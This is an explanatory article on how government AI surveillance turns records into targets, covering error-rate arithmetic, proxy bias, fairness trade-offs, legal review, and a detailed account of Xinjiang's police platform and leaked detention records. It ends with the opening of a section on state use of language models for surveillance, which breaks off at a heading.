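# Government AI surveillance and who counts as a target

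## How data about a person turns into a decision to target them

Government surveillance is the systematic gathering of information about people by public authorities. Police use it to find suspects, welfare offices to find fraud, border services to find people without papers, armies to find enemies, and some governments to find their critics. For most of its history, it relied on human labour, such as officers following suspects and clerks reading files. Artificial intelligence (AI), which in this field mostly means software that finds patterns in large sets of records, now lets governments search a whole population's records and pick out individuals with little human labour.

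A target is a person an agency singles out to watch, stop, investigate, detain or attack. US intelligence law gives the word its own technical meaning, which matters in the dispute over Pentagon AI contracts. Almost everyone appears in some government database, but few people become targets. A rule or trained model, combined with a cut-off, determines who does, and officials or their contractors choose both.

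### Five steps from a record to an action

The path runs through collection, data linkage, inference, a threshold or list, and action by an official.

Data about people is often collected long before any officer has a reason to look for them. The company Clearview scraped millions of pictures from social media and used them to build a face search tool. Police in at least 600 jurisdictions reportedly use it, according to the Stanford law professor Engstrom in *The Automated State* (2024).

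Data linkage then joins records about the same person from separate sources. This adds information that no single source contains, but it can also introduce a new kind of error by combining the records of two people who share a name and date of birth. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who did not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check using data from the web wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when an official looked into the result.

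Inference turns the linked data into a claim about the person. The claim may come from a written rule ("crossed the border twice in a month"), a face match, or a language model that processes a person's messages and labels the writer as a supporter of a banned group or not. It may also be a risk score, a number or grade that ranks people by their estimated likelihood of being of interest. Engstrom and Ho (2020) describe one such system at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Investment advisers must file long disclosures with the agency. Software extracts the text, groups similar documents and looks for unusual ones. A model trained on earlier filings that had links to enforcement referrals then rates each adviser as high, medium or low risk. The model combines the votes of many decision trees to produce the rating.

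A threshold is the score above which a system flags someone. At the SEC it sits between "medium" and "high", so only advisers with the top rating go on to enforcement staff. In a face search, a watchlist determines whom the system looks for, and a threshold determines how close a match must be. Changing one of these settings can add thousands of people to the flagged group. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, a Tech Policy Press commentary on US agencies, calls such design choices "invisible policymaking" because they settle outcomes across many cases without the public notice and comment that US law requires for formal rules.

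An official then acts on the system's output. In Detroit, police jailed Robert Williams, a Black man, for thirty hours after a face recognition system wrongly matched his face to a suspect's. The usual safeguard is to have a person check the output before anyone acts on it, but the quality of this review varies a great deal. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) warns in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, that officials may rubber-stamp a computer's advice because they lack the time or skill to question it, or because following it shifts the blame. SEC staff, who used their tool voluntarily, by contrast often weren't persuaded by a bare "high risk" rating and wanted to know which part of a disclosure had triggered it. Engstrom and Ho report that this pushed the agency's technologists to build explanations into their models,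 but that managers could end the arrangement by making the tool compulsory.

### Rare targets and false flags

How often such a chain targets the wrong people depends on both the software and how rare the real targets are.

Suppose an agency searches a population of 1,000,000 for 100 people who are planning attacks. The base rate, or the share of the population planning attacks, is 0.01%. The system correctly flags 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which is its false positive rate.

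- Planners flagged: 90% of 100 = 90
- Other people flagged: 0.1% of 999,900 ≈ 1,000
- Precision, the share of flagged people who really are planners: 90 ÷ 1,090 ≈ 8%

About eleven out of every twelve flagged people have done nothing. Yet the agency could truthfully announce that its system is right about 99.9% of the population, since it correctly leaves almost everyone alone. If the same system scans a population of 1,000,000 in which 10,000 people are what it looks for, it flags 9,000 of them and 990 others, and its precision rises to 90%. A vendor's test on a sample full of known offenders is therefore a poor guide to how the system will do in a crowd.

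Raising the threshold reduces false flags but misses more planners. If a stricter setting catches only 60 of the 100 planners but cuts the false flags to 100, precision rises to about 38%, and 40 planners go unnoticed instead of 10. Which setting is better depends on what happens to the people it flags. A precision of 8% may be tolerable if a flag leads a careful analyst to spend ten minutes on a file, but not if it leads to a raid.

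Human review can also raise precision if reviewers actually examine each flag. At the looser setting, if they clear nine out of ten of the wrongly flagged people and mistakenly clear one in ten of the flagged planners, 81 planners and about 100 others remain, a precision of about 45%. If reviewers approve every flag, precision stays at 8%.

These averages can also hide large differences between groups. For example, two equal halves of the same population could each contain 50 planners but have different false positive rates.

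| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Planners | 50 | 50 |
| Planners flagged | 45 | 45 |
| False positive rate | 0.02% | 0.18% |
| Others flagged | about 100 | about 900 |
| Precision | about 31% | about 5% |

An innocent member of group B is nine times as likely to come under suspicion as an innocent member of group A, but the overall false positive rate is still 0.1%, so an agency that publishes only that figure does not reveal the difference. Actual error rates by race are available for British police face searches, which raise much the same questions about who checks the groups separately and at which threshold.

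### How a group comes to be over-targeted

The most direct way to target people is a rule that names the group, such as an instruction to check every man under forty from a certain country. Simple software can apply such a rule to millions of records. Because the rule is written down, a journalist or a court can at least read it.

A system can also target a group without naming it by using a proxy, a recorded trait such as language or postcode that stands in for one the system does not use openly, such as ethnicity. Suppose a population of 1,000,000 includes a minority of 100,000, and 90% of the minority and 1% of everyone else speak a certain language at home. A rule that flags speakers of the language picks out 90,000 members of the minority and 9,000 other people, so the flagged group is 91% minority even though the rule never mentions ethnicity. Even if most of the people an agency wants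 speak the language, that does little to justify the rule. If all 100 planners from the earlier example spoke it, 98,900 of the 99,000 speakers would still be innocent.

Systems that learn from past decisions pick up the traits associated with those decisions, so they can use proxies that nobody deliberately chose. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, based on its files from earlier years. The program marked down women and people with an immigrant background, as the human selectors before it evidently had. Bias can also enter through the definition of what the system should look for. An employer who defines a good worker as one who is rarely late will disadvantage people who live far from the city centre, including immigrants if they tend to be poorer and live further out. Defining a target by "suspicious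 travel" or "irregular income" could have a similar effect in a government system.

Software can also make more errors on one group than on another, as it does on group B in the table, even when the rule is neutral and no proxy is involved. One common cause is training data that includes very few people from a group, which the Berkeley law professor Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, treats as a central source of biased results. This route is the hardest to see from outside, because a person whom a system wrongly flags knows about only one error, and showing a pattern requires testing many people from each group.

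### Two meanings of a fair score

There is more than one reasonable way to treat the groups alike, and these ways can conflict, which complicates the obvious remedy of requiring the system to do so.

The conflict between these two measures of fairness became famous through COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The journalist Julia Angwin and colleagues found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher-risk more often than white defendants. Others replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score went on to reoffend at similar rates. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) showed that both findings can be true at once and that, except in special cases, a calibrated score must have some imbalance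 of this kind in its errors.

Suppose a system gives each person a high or low score. In each of two groups, 60% of those with a high score and 20% of those with a low score are people the system is meant to find, so a score means the same thing in both groups. The groups differ only in how many of their members score high.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| High scores | 200 (120 rightly, 80 wrongly) | 500 (300 rightly, 200 wrongly) |
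| Low scores | 800 (160 missed, 640 rightly cleared) | 500 (100 missed, 400 rightly cleared) |
| Base rate | 28% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 80 of 720, or 11% | 200 of 600, or 33% |

An innocent member of group D is three times as likely to get a high score as an innocent member of group C. To bring D's false positive rate down to 11%, the agency would have to act on only about a third of D's high scorers. It would then act on people in C whose risk is 60% while leaving alone some people in D with the same risk.

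The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues concerns average scores, which generalise error rates. They ask for three things. Scores should be calibrated in each group. The people who are what the system looks for should get the same average score in both groups. So should the people who are not. Call the second of these averages *y* and the third *x*, and let *p* be a group's base rate. If scores are calibrated, the average score across the whole group must equal *p*. That average is also made up of the two kinds of people in their proportions:

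*p* = *p*·*y* + (1 − *p*)·*x*, which rearranges to *x* ÷ (1 − *y*) = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

The left side of the last equation is the same for both groups, by assumption, but the right side depends on the group's base rate. So either the base rates are equal or *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, in which case the system predicts perfectly and the division is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that coming close to all three conditions requires coming close to one of these two cases. The result doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a panel of human officers as much as to a model.

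An agency has good reasons to want both calibration and equal errors. Without calibration, an official who sees two people with the same score has a reason to treat them differently by group. Equal errors matter because the innocent people in group D did nothing to warrant the extra attention they get. The mathematics doesn't determine which test an agency should use, but it does show that passing one test isn't enough to make a system fair.

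Calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes a hypothetical case in which loan applicants of all races default at similar rates within each postcode, but Black applicants live mostly in postcodes with high default rates. A lender who scored people by postcode alone, ignoring what set reliable applicants apart from their neighbours, would have calibrated scores but still turn away many good Black borrowers.

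The impossibility theorem does not justify the ninefold difference between groups A and B, because they had the same base rate. The system was worse at judging members of B, and a flag on them was weaker evidence. An agency that cites the theorem has to show that its groups differ in base rate. The COMPAS records measured future arrests, which depend partly on where police look, so they may not show whether groups differ in how often they reoffend.

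### Records that confirm themselves

Crime records depend on where police patrol, and this dependence can reinforce itself when the records guide later patrols. For example, two districts, North and South, might have the same amount of crime. The police have ten patrol teams, and each records five offences a month wherever it goes. Out of habit, the police send six teams to North and four to South, so they record 30 offences a month in North and 20 in South.

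If a model assigns teams in proportion to recorded offences, it again sends six to North and four to South, and the next month's records appear to justify the old split. If the model instead moves one team each month to the district with more recorded crime, all ten teams are in North after four months, and the records show 50 offences there and none in South. Engstrom and Ho describe research by Danielle Ensign and colleagues on this second pattern, the "runaway feedback loop", in which police may return to the same neighbourhoods repeatedly even when the underlying crime rate is random.

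The same problem occurs outside policing. The SEC trained its tools for spotting insider trading on data that its staff had requested in earlier investigations. That data reflects the staff's hunches and leaves out most of the market. Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. Katyal notes that Black families were referred more often, sometimes over events as slight as a missed doctor's appointment, and so were likely to be over-represented in the data behind the score.

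Random checks are a known partial remedy. The US tax authority has long audited some returns at random, which gives it records that do not depend on anyone's suspicion. A police force could similarly send a few patrols to places chosen at random, though these patrols would tend to find little. In some settings, random checks have a more serious drawback than wasted effort, because they also fall on innocent people.

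Engstrom objects that critics compare these systems with an ideal that never existed. Police without data send patrols based on anecdote and instinct, which can be much worse, and purely human child protection was also deeply biased. On this view, a central model concentrates bias but also makes it easier to find and fix, because there is one model to correct instead of hundreds of separate judgements. This is a strong argument against going back to hunches, but it depends on the agency testing the model against something other than its own records, and on someone outside the agency being able to make it do so.

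### Choosing whom to investigate and deciding a case

The second condition is weak in many legal systems, and weakest at the targeting stage. Katyal describes Huq's distinction between two ways a state uses AI. In targeting, the system helps decide whom to investigate or where to send resources. In adjudication, it makes the kind of decision a judge would make, such as whether a person broke a rule, keeps a benefit or goes to prison. Katyal adds a third use, evidence, as when software analyses a driver's breath for alcohol. According to Katyal, Huq thinks the Constitution only weakly constrains the harms these systems do to equality, due process and privacy.

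A formal decision about a person at least gives them something to contest. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in *State v. Loomis* that a risk score cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. In West Virginia, the Medicaid funding of a woman with severe developmental disabilities fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a proprietary algorithm. A federal court sided with her on due process grounds because nobody could say which factors went into the result. Teachers in Houston won a similar ruling against a secret scoring system that had led to twelve dismissals. In each case, people could identify the decision and what they had lost, and a judge could ask for the reasons.

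A person whom an agency has only selected for investigation usually cannot challenge the selection in court, and can at most wait for the outcome and contest that. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), opponents of the death penalty wanted the US Food and Drug Administration to act against prisons over the drugs they used in executions. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. *FTC v. Standard Oil* (1980) had already blocked most challenges by companies to an agency's decision to open proceedings against them. Engstrom reads the later case law to mean that almost any challenge to the algorithm that selected the targets would fail at the start.

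The courts reasoned that agencies know better than judges how to spend a limited budget, and that lawsuits work well for stopping a specific harm to a specific person but badly for reforming an agency. They also thought that when hundreds of officers each follow their own leads, no court can reconstruct why they chose one suspect over another. This last reason is much weaker when a single model selects the suspects, because the model, its inputs and its threshold can all be inspected. Engstrom and Ho say formal models could make enforcement more accountable than the judgement of scattered staff does, but could also make it less accountable.

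Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The regulation does not apply to criminal and security investigations, as Huq points out. Even where such a right exists, it covers only fully automated decisions, so it does not apply when a system flags people for an officer to approve.

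National security cases involve secrecy as well as deference. *AI and National Security Profiling* (Hobart, 2024) argues that existing US precedent gives too little protection against biased investigations. People who sue face limits on claims against federal officials, and the state secrets doctrine lets the government withhold evidence.

Huq argues that courts enforce constitutional rights one lawsuit at a time, while the harm comes from choices about a whole system, such as its training data. *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State* therefore calls for a mix of regulation before a system goes into use and collective litigation afterwards. On race, Huq (2019) would judge a criminal justice algorithm by its long-run effects on racial stratification rather than by abstract definitions of fairness. That standard would catch feedback, which a one-off test of error rates can miss.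 But courts would have to forecast social effects over years, and judges who already hesitate to second-guess an agency's priorities may be even more reluctant to do that.

The two uses are harder to separate in practice than in legal doctrine. An investigation in Allegheny County can lead to help for a struggling family or to the removal of a child. Williams spent a night in a cell because police wrongly picked him out as a suspect. The more an agency does based on a flag alone, the less of the harm a later hearing can undo.

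## Xinjiang's police platform and the sorting of a whole population

In Xinjiang, a region in north-west China, an alert from a police computer system could lead to months in a camp without any hearing. About 26 million people live there. The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), puts the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, at about 45% of the population and the Han Chinese, China's majority, at about 42%. Kazakhs, Kyrgyz, Hui and other smaller groups make up the rest.

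Riots broke out in Xinjiang's capital, Urumqi, in 2009, and attacks in other Chinese cities later killed scores of people. In May 2014 the government launched "Strike Hard", a campaign against terrorism, which it linked to religious extremism and separatism. One of the campaign's main tools was the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP, which gathers records on the region's residents and sends officers the names of people to investigate.

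### What the platform collected

China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, announced in March 2016 that it had a contract to build a program that would collate information on people's everyday behaviour and flag unusual activity to predict terrorism. Much of what outsiders know about the resulting platform comes from *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), for which Human Rights Watch studied purchasing notices and reverse-engineered the app that officers use to communicate with the platform.

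The platform collects data from cameras, some of which recognise faces, and from devices that pick up the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints read identity cards, and some have gates called "data doors" that also collect identifying numbers from people's phones without their knowledge. The platform also receives visitor logs from housing compounds and schools, and apparently parcel delivery records and electricity readings. Since July 2016 some petrol stations have made drivers swipe an identity card before filling up, so the platform can compare the person at the pump with the car's registered owner.

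Officials collect the rest of the information in person. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit households regularly, and a later programme sent more than a million to stay in people's homes. The app has fields for height, blood type, political affiliation and the colour of a person's car, and the platform links all of this to the person's national identity number.

Linking records by number avoids the kind of mix-up between namesakes through which Catherine Taylor lost her housing assistance in Arkansas. But it also makes any mismatch between a person and their registered phone or car look like evidence. A student abroad, whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin, said that police rang her mother and asked how long she had had her phone number. Her mother said 11 years, the police insisted on seven, and she was so frightened that she accidentally cut off the call. She then got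 a new SIM card using her son's identity card. Two days later the authorities detained mother and son for buying the card and using it to call Aylin.

### The rules in the police app

Human Rights Watch obtained the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. They examined a version from November 2017, rebuilding some screens and learning about others from the source code. They had no password and never connected to the platform's servers, so they could see the alerts, questions and menus that officers saw but no records of real people, and the central system remained largely unknown. A person who had known the app in Xinjiang recognised the screens. CETC did not answer a letter about the app.

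Officers use the app to enter personal data, report people or events they find suspicious, and carry out "investigative missions" that the platform sends them. One menu lists 36 "person types" marked for special attention. A few have a plausible connection to violence, such as relatives of people who blew themselves up and people who know welding and how to make explosives. Many do not, including unofficial imams, people who went on the Hajj pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission, people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm", and families with more children than the law allowed. The menu also includes anyone who has given up a smartphone, seldom uses the front door, or fails to join activities the local government organises. Another list names 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp, Viber, Telegram and many virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get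 around censorship.

Much of what the app revealed was a set of simple rules, though Chinese authorities have described such systems as sophisticated and predictive. Under these rules, officers investigate anyone driving a car registered to someone else and find out why a phone has dropped off the network. For unusual electricity use, the officer picks an explanation from a menu, such as new appliances, renovation or farming. The menu also includes "no explanation", which counts as suspicious.

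The police did use machine learning to identify people. The app uses face recognition from the Chinese company Face++ to check whether a face matches the photo on an identity card, and cameras apply similar software in public places. Researchers with ties to CETC and the Xinjiang police had published work on predicting a person's threat level from electricity use. Human Rights Watch could not establish how far the central system used such methods to decide who was dangerous, and the leaked documents contain no sign of a model trained on past cases. The available evidence suggests that machine learning helped the police watch everyone, while officials set the criteria for suspicion in advance.

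### One flag, from alert to camp

The Aksu List, a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, includes a woman whom Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) calls Ms T. The platform had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries". Her entry lists four calls she received from a foreign number in March 2017, with their length to the second. Human Rights Watch rang the number and reached Ms T's sister.

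In the app, contact with someone abroad is one of the "four associations", along with links to people on the run, people under special watch and people connected with the clues in a case. After an alert of this kind, an officer questions the person, records details of the relationship, and marks whether the person seems suspicious and needs further investigation. Police interrogated Ms T around the detention date on the list and asked specifically about her sister. Ms T went to a "political education" camp. Her sister later heard through an intermediary that Ms T was working in a factory five days a week and could go home only at weekends, which the sister believes is against her will.

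An officer reviewed the flag and confirmed that Ms T had a relative abroad, but nobody had to show that the calls had anything to do with violence. China's constitution requires a prosecutor or a court to approve arrests. Human Rights Watch found no sign that either took part in these detentions, which police and other administrative officials decided alone.

The officers were also under surveillance. The app scores them on the tasks they complete, and the authorities detained officials they considered disloyal. One official told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that after quotas came in, "we began to arrest people randomly", accusing drunkards, lazy people and those who argued with neighbours of extremism. Later, the official said, colleagues were too tired or too troubled by conscience to do the checks properly. They asked leading questions, along the lines of "you were working in the fields,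 weren't you?", and recorded that all was well. Officers therefore both detained people without good reason and cleared people without proper checks, depending more on pressure from above than on what they learned at the door.

The system also limited the movement of people outside detention. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved freely for a week after police released him from a detention centre. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and officers took him to a police station. They told him that the list changed every day and advised him to stay away from public places.

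### One week in June 2017

The best figures on how flags became detentions come from the China Cables, secret documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published in 2019. One of them, the Xinjiang Party Committee's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), reports that from 19 to 25 June 2017 the platform sent local authorities the names of 24,412 people it had flagged as suspicious in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang.

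| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "Education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminal detention | 706 | 3% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 2% |

The document or its English translation contains small errors, but they make little difference to the shares. For instance, the prefecture figures for people flagged add up to 24,612, which is 200 too many.

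Of the 18,485 people who had a recorded outcome and whom officials could detain, officials detained 16,389, or 89%, and put the rest under surveillance. The table of outcomes has no line for people whom officers checked and cleared, although up to 419 people with no recorded outcome may have been cleared. In the previous section's worked example, careful reviewers raised a system's precision by throwing out most of its false flags, but review in southern Xinjiang that week threw out almost no flags.

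The system's precision is harder to state because it depends on what the system was meant to find. If it was meant to find people whom police would treat as criminal suspects, its precision was about 3%. Officials would answer that the other detainees needed re-education, so flagging them was also correct. Once a beard or a phone call is enough to make someone a legitimate target, almost any flag on a person with that trait counts as correct, and there is no longer a basis for calling the person innocent or the flag a false positive.

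The bulletin also addressed bad data. Officers had found people who had moved away, phones registered under other names, borrowed identity documents, and dead people whose papers were still in use. The regional command called people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and ordered prefectures to trace them, though such results could also have been a reason to doubt the flags. Public officials and students got milder treatment. An official with no proven problem could clear things up with his employer and sign a guarantee, and students were to receive "criticism and education".

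The command also told prefectures to respond more severely to people whose tags carried more weight, and to increase the severity when members of a group had several tags between them. This resembles a points system, in which harmless traits can add up to a serious case. If using WhatsApp, travelling to another county and having a brother abroad each add weight, a person with all three looks more dangerous, even if none of them is evidence of violence.

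In a statement that ICIJ published, China denied that any such documents or orders existed, but linguists and other experts verified the files. OHCHR took steps to check a number of leaked Xinjiang documents and judged them highly likely to be authentic. It could not check others, and it did not base any finding on a leaked document alone.

### Reasons for detention on the Aksu List

The Aksu List goes beyond the bulletin's totals by giving a reason for each detention, usually in a sentence or two. It dates from late 2018 and covers detentions from mid-2016 onward, with well over 100 on the busiest day. Radio Free Asia's Uyghur Service passed it to Human Rights Watch, which tested it in several ways. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 names as those of close relatives. Of 27 Chinese mobile numbers in the file, 14 were on the messaging service WeChat, and most of those profiles appeared to belong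 to Uyghurs from Aksu.

Its reasons largely match the app's categories, though the app was code for officers and the list a record of what happened to people.

| Ground for suspicion | Examples in the police app | Examples on the Aksu List |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | preaching as an unofficial imam; unauthorised Hajj | studying the Quran without permission; wearing a veil or long beard |
| Travel | going abroad "for too long"; moving out of one's registered area | trips to Turkey or Saudi Arabia, but also to Urumqi or Beijing |
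| Relatives and contacts | links to people abroad or under watch | a relative in a banned group |
| Phone | WhatsApp, Viber, VPNs | Skype, VPNs, the file-sharing app Zapya |
| Disappearing from view | a phone, car or identity card that goes "off-grid" | switching off a phone repeatedly |

Some of the reasons for detention date back decades. One man had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and "let his wife wear a veil" in the early 2000s. A woman had visited the city of Kashgar once and spent one night in Hotan, both in 2013. Officials detained other people for being "generally untrustworthy", for not paying rent on land, or for being young, recorded as having been born after the 1980s.

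About 10% of the entries, or just over 200, mention terrorism or extremism. Officials did not accuse any of these people of committing, plotting or supporting violence. About one in five had downloaded or shared material that officials considered extremist. The others were relatives of someone who had done so or of someone detained for terrorism or extremism. By these figures, only about 2% of the people on the list were there for terrorist or extremist material of their own, and the list does not describe that material. Some of the rest may have had a real connection to violence that officials left out of the spreadsheet, but officials had every reason to record it.

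Another leaked spreadsheet, the Karakax List, covers 311 Uyghurs and records whether officials thought they should stay in detention. OHCHR found similar reasons for detention in the list, including applying for a passport and then not leaving the country. Former detainees told OHCHR that officials had sent them to a camp for downloading WhatsApp, or had simply said there was a quota to fill.

### Whether the rules stood in for being Uyghur

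Human Rights Watch points out that most of the behaviour the app treats as suspicious has no religious or ethnic content. Han residents may also borrow a car or use a lot of electricity, which are two of the behaviours it flags. The platform appears to collect data on everyone in Xinjiang. According to an official rebuttal in China Daily, surveillance measures there do not target any ethnic group, and the equipment cannot automatically identify one.

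The religious rules clearly work as proxies, since those on unauthorised Hajj, Quran study and Islamic marriage contracts flag Muslims and almost no Han residents. But they don't separate Uyghurs from Kazakhs or Hui. "Sensitive" countries such as Turkey and Kyrgyzstan are a weaker proxy, because Turkic Muslims are more likely than Han Chinese to have relatives there.

A neutral rule can have the same effect if the police watch one group more closely. Suppose a town has 1,000 Uyghur and 1,000 Han residents, and in each group 50 people use a phone registered to someone else. If checkpoints scan 90% of the Uyghurs and 10% of the Han, the rule flags 45 Uyghurs and 5 Han. OHCHR received reports of a similar disparity, with officers systematically checking members of ethnic minorities at roadblocks and airports while others passed through "green channels".

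The rules about relationships then widen the gap between the numbers of Uyghurs and Han under suspicion. One part of the app names twelve categories of "problematic" person, all of them relatives or associates of someone else, such as a migrant, a person police recently detained, or someone who has just opened a new phone account. If officers look into three relatives as well as each person flagged in the example, 180 Uyghurs and 20 Han come under suspicion instead of 45 and five. Each new detention also gives the platform more relatives to flag, much as patrols in the previous section produced the crime records that justified the next patrols.

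The Aksu List seems to come from a part of Aksu where Uyghurs make up 80% of the population. A process blind to ethnicity would have put around 400 people from other groups among its 2,000 detainees, but Human Rights Watch is confident that there were none. Neutral rules about phones and cars could hardly have produced this result alone, even if checkpoints treated groups unequally. Either the religious rules and officials' own choices removed everyone else, or the authorities kept a separate list for Uyghurs. The Aksu List covers only people in detention, and nobody outside the government has figures on flags by ethnicity, so it is impossible to say how much of the sorting the software did and how much officials did.

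The Chinese manufacturers Dahua and Hikvision made cameras designed to detect Uyghurs, according to *Hikvision Pelco Cameras Pictured in CBS Feature on Xinjiang*, an article by the surveillance trade publication IPVM. These cameras contradict the official claim that monitoring equipment cannot recognise ethnicity, but their existence doesn't establish that the platform used them.

### The UN assessment and Beijing's defence

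On 31 August 2022 OHCHR published its assessment of human rights in Xinjiang. Its staff had reviewed laws, official statistics, leaked documents and satellite images, and interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge, 26 of whom said they had been detained or had worked in a facility. They concluded that China had committed serious human rights violations, that it had arbitrarily detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims at least between 2017 and 2019, and that this might amount to crimes against humanity.

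Xinjiang's rules on "extremification" and a list of 75 signs of religious extremism included beards, rejecting television and suddenly giving up alcohol. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) called the link between such signs and terrorism simplistic and warned that officials could use them to profile people by ethnicity and religion. Officials began the wave of referrals to camps in April 2017, but Xinjiang did not amend its regulations to authorise the camps until October 2018. None of the former detainees OHCHR interviewed had seen a lawyer.

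Beijing describes the camps as vocational training centres, in which people involved in minor extremist acts received education instead of punishment, and says that all trainees had "graduated" by December 2019. As evidence of the threat, it says that militants launched thousands of attacks in Xinjiang between 1990 and the end of 2016, and that from 2014 the authorities broke up 1,588 violent gangs, arrested 12,995 terrorists and seized 2,052 explosive devices. It reports no terrorist incidents since 2016. In a 131-page response to the UN, it accused "anti-China forces" of using the Uyghur issue to destabilise the region, according to Macau Daily Times. China Daily published a reply arguing that Western countries also use cameras to watch streets and airports, and that Xinjiang's use of them was modest by comparison.

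The terrorist threat was real. Bombs killed people in Urumqi, and OHCHR noted international concern about Uyghur fighters in Syria and Afghanistan. But the figures do not support the method. In one week of June 2017, officials in four prefectures detained more people than the government says it arrested as terrorists across the whole region in about five years. The end of the attacks is weak evidence that the camps worked, because by the government's own dates the attacks stopped before the mass referrals of April 2017. Policing since 2014 might explain why they stopped, though the government could argue that the camps prevented further attacks. A fall in attacks cannot show that the platform chose the right people, because detaining a large part of a population can reduce violence even if nearly everyone detained is harmless.

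OHCHR accepted that the centres might have shrunk or closed, but found signs that the authorities were relying more on long prison sentences instead. In August 2024, after a visit to the region and talks with Chinese officials, the office said it understood that many problematic laws and policies were still in place, according to WorldECR's *UN OHCHR on China* (2024). The Chinese foreign ministry responded that Xinjiang was "at its best in history", VOA reported.

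### Suppliers and the demand for police AI

A Chinese state company built the platform, but private and foreign firms contributed to it or to the wider surveillance of the region. Human Rights Watch found Baidu's map software in the app, as well as Face++. Hikvision, a CETC subsidiary, won a contract to supply equipment in 2017. The American company Thermo Fisher Scientific sold Xinjiang's police some of their DNA sequencers while the authorities were collecting samples from residents aged 12 to 65, and announced in February 2019 that it would stop. DNA samples that a Yale geneticist had shared with a researcher at China's Ministry of Public Security helped the ministry identify Uyghurs from their genes.

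In September 2025 the Associated Press published an investigation of foreign suppliers that covered much more than Xinjiang. It reported that American technology companies had to a large degree designed and built China's surveillance state over decades, and had known more about how police would use their products than the public had realised. Companies that replied said they had followed the law and US export controls. That may be true, but many of the sales took place before the controls did, so compliance does not resolve the problem.

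Elsewhere in China, local authorities bought more face recognition after unrest in their area than before it, according to *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which combined protests recorded in news reports with government purchasing contracts. Because police spending might itself affect protests, the study also used the weather, which influences whether people take to the streets but should have no direct effect on police budgets. In places that already had more of the technology, weather that would usually bring people out led to less unrest. The firms that won the contracts went on to produce more software for both commercial customers and the state, and became more likely to export.

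These results suggest that repression and a successful AI industry can strengthen each other, contrary to the common assumption that autocracy stifles innovation. The evidence on protests is less certain, because news reports miss unrest that censors keep out of the press, and places with more cameras may also be better at hiding it. Contracts record what police bought, but not whom the cameras picked out or how often they were wrong.

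CETC has also sold the Xinjiang model in Yinchuan, where it built a platform with the same name for nearly $43 million, according to a January 2020 purchasing document. Yinchuan is the capital of Ningxia, the region with China's highest concentration of Hui Muslims. Human Rights Watch could not establish how the police there use the platform. In Xinjiang, officials have used the platform's data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to choose "politically reliable" people for factory work in other parts of China.

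More recent work concerns what people say. *The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, has a chapter on the surveillance of ethnic minorities. According to a summary of the findings on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist (*'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*), the Chinese government gives researchers money and incentives to build large language models for languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, explicitly to monitor and control what people say online, including outside China. The Human Rights Foundation, ASPI's partner, says the effort also covers Mongolian and Korean, and extends to audio and video.

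With the 2017 app, an officer had to take a person's phone and search it for banned software or recordings. Police could use a model trained on Uyghur to analyze the conversations themselves, at a scale that Uyghur-speaking officers could not match. There is evidence that the government is funding such models, but this does not show that the Xinjiang platform already uses them. Adding their output as another tag would be a small technical step. The Human Rights Foundation also reports that the Communist Party is pushing courts to use AI to recommend judgments and sentences. This matters more in Xinjiang now that prison sentences may be replacing the camps, because a trial there could be the first time anyone independent of the police examines why a person became a target.

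## Language models used to watch dissidents at home and abroad

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text that can summarise, translate, answer questions and write computer code. The best-known ones include OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, both made by American companies. Both run on computers that the companies control, so the companies can search what users type for misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes surveillance operations the company found between January and July of that year, in which state agencies, their contractors and spyware sellers used Claude. OpenAI has published similar cases since February 2025.

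The AI companies behind these reports can see the instructions that operators typed and the answers they got, which researchers never could in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch could read the menus of the police app there but could not watch the central system at work. The companies can rarely see, however, what happened to the people concerned.

### What a language model adds

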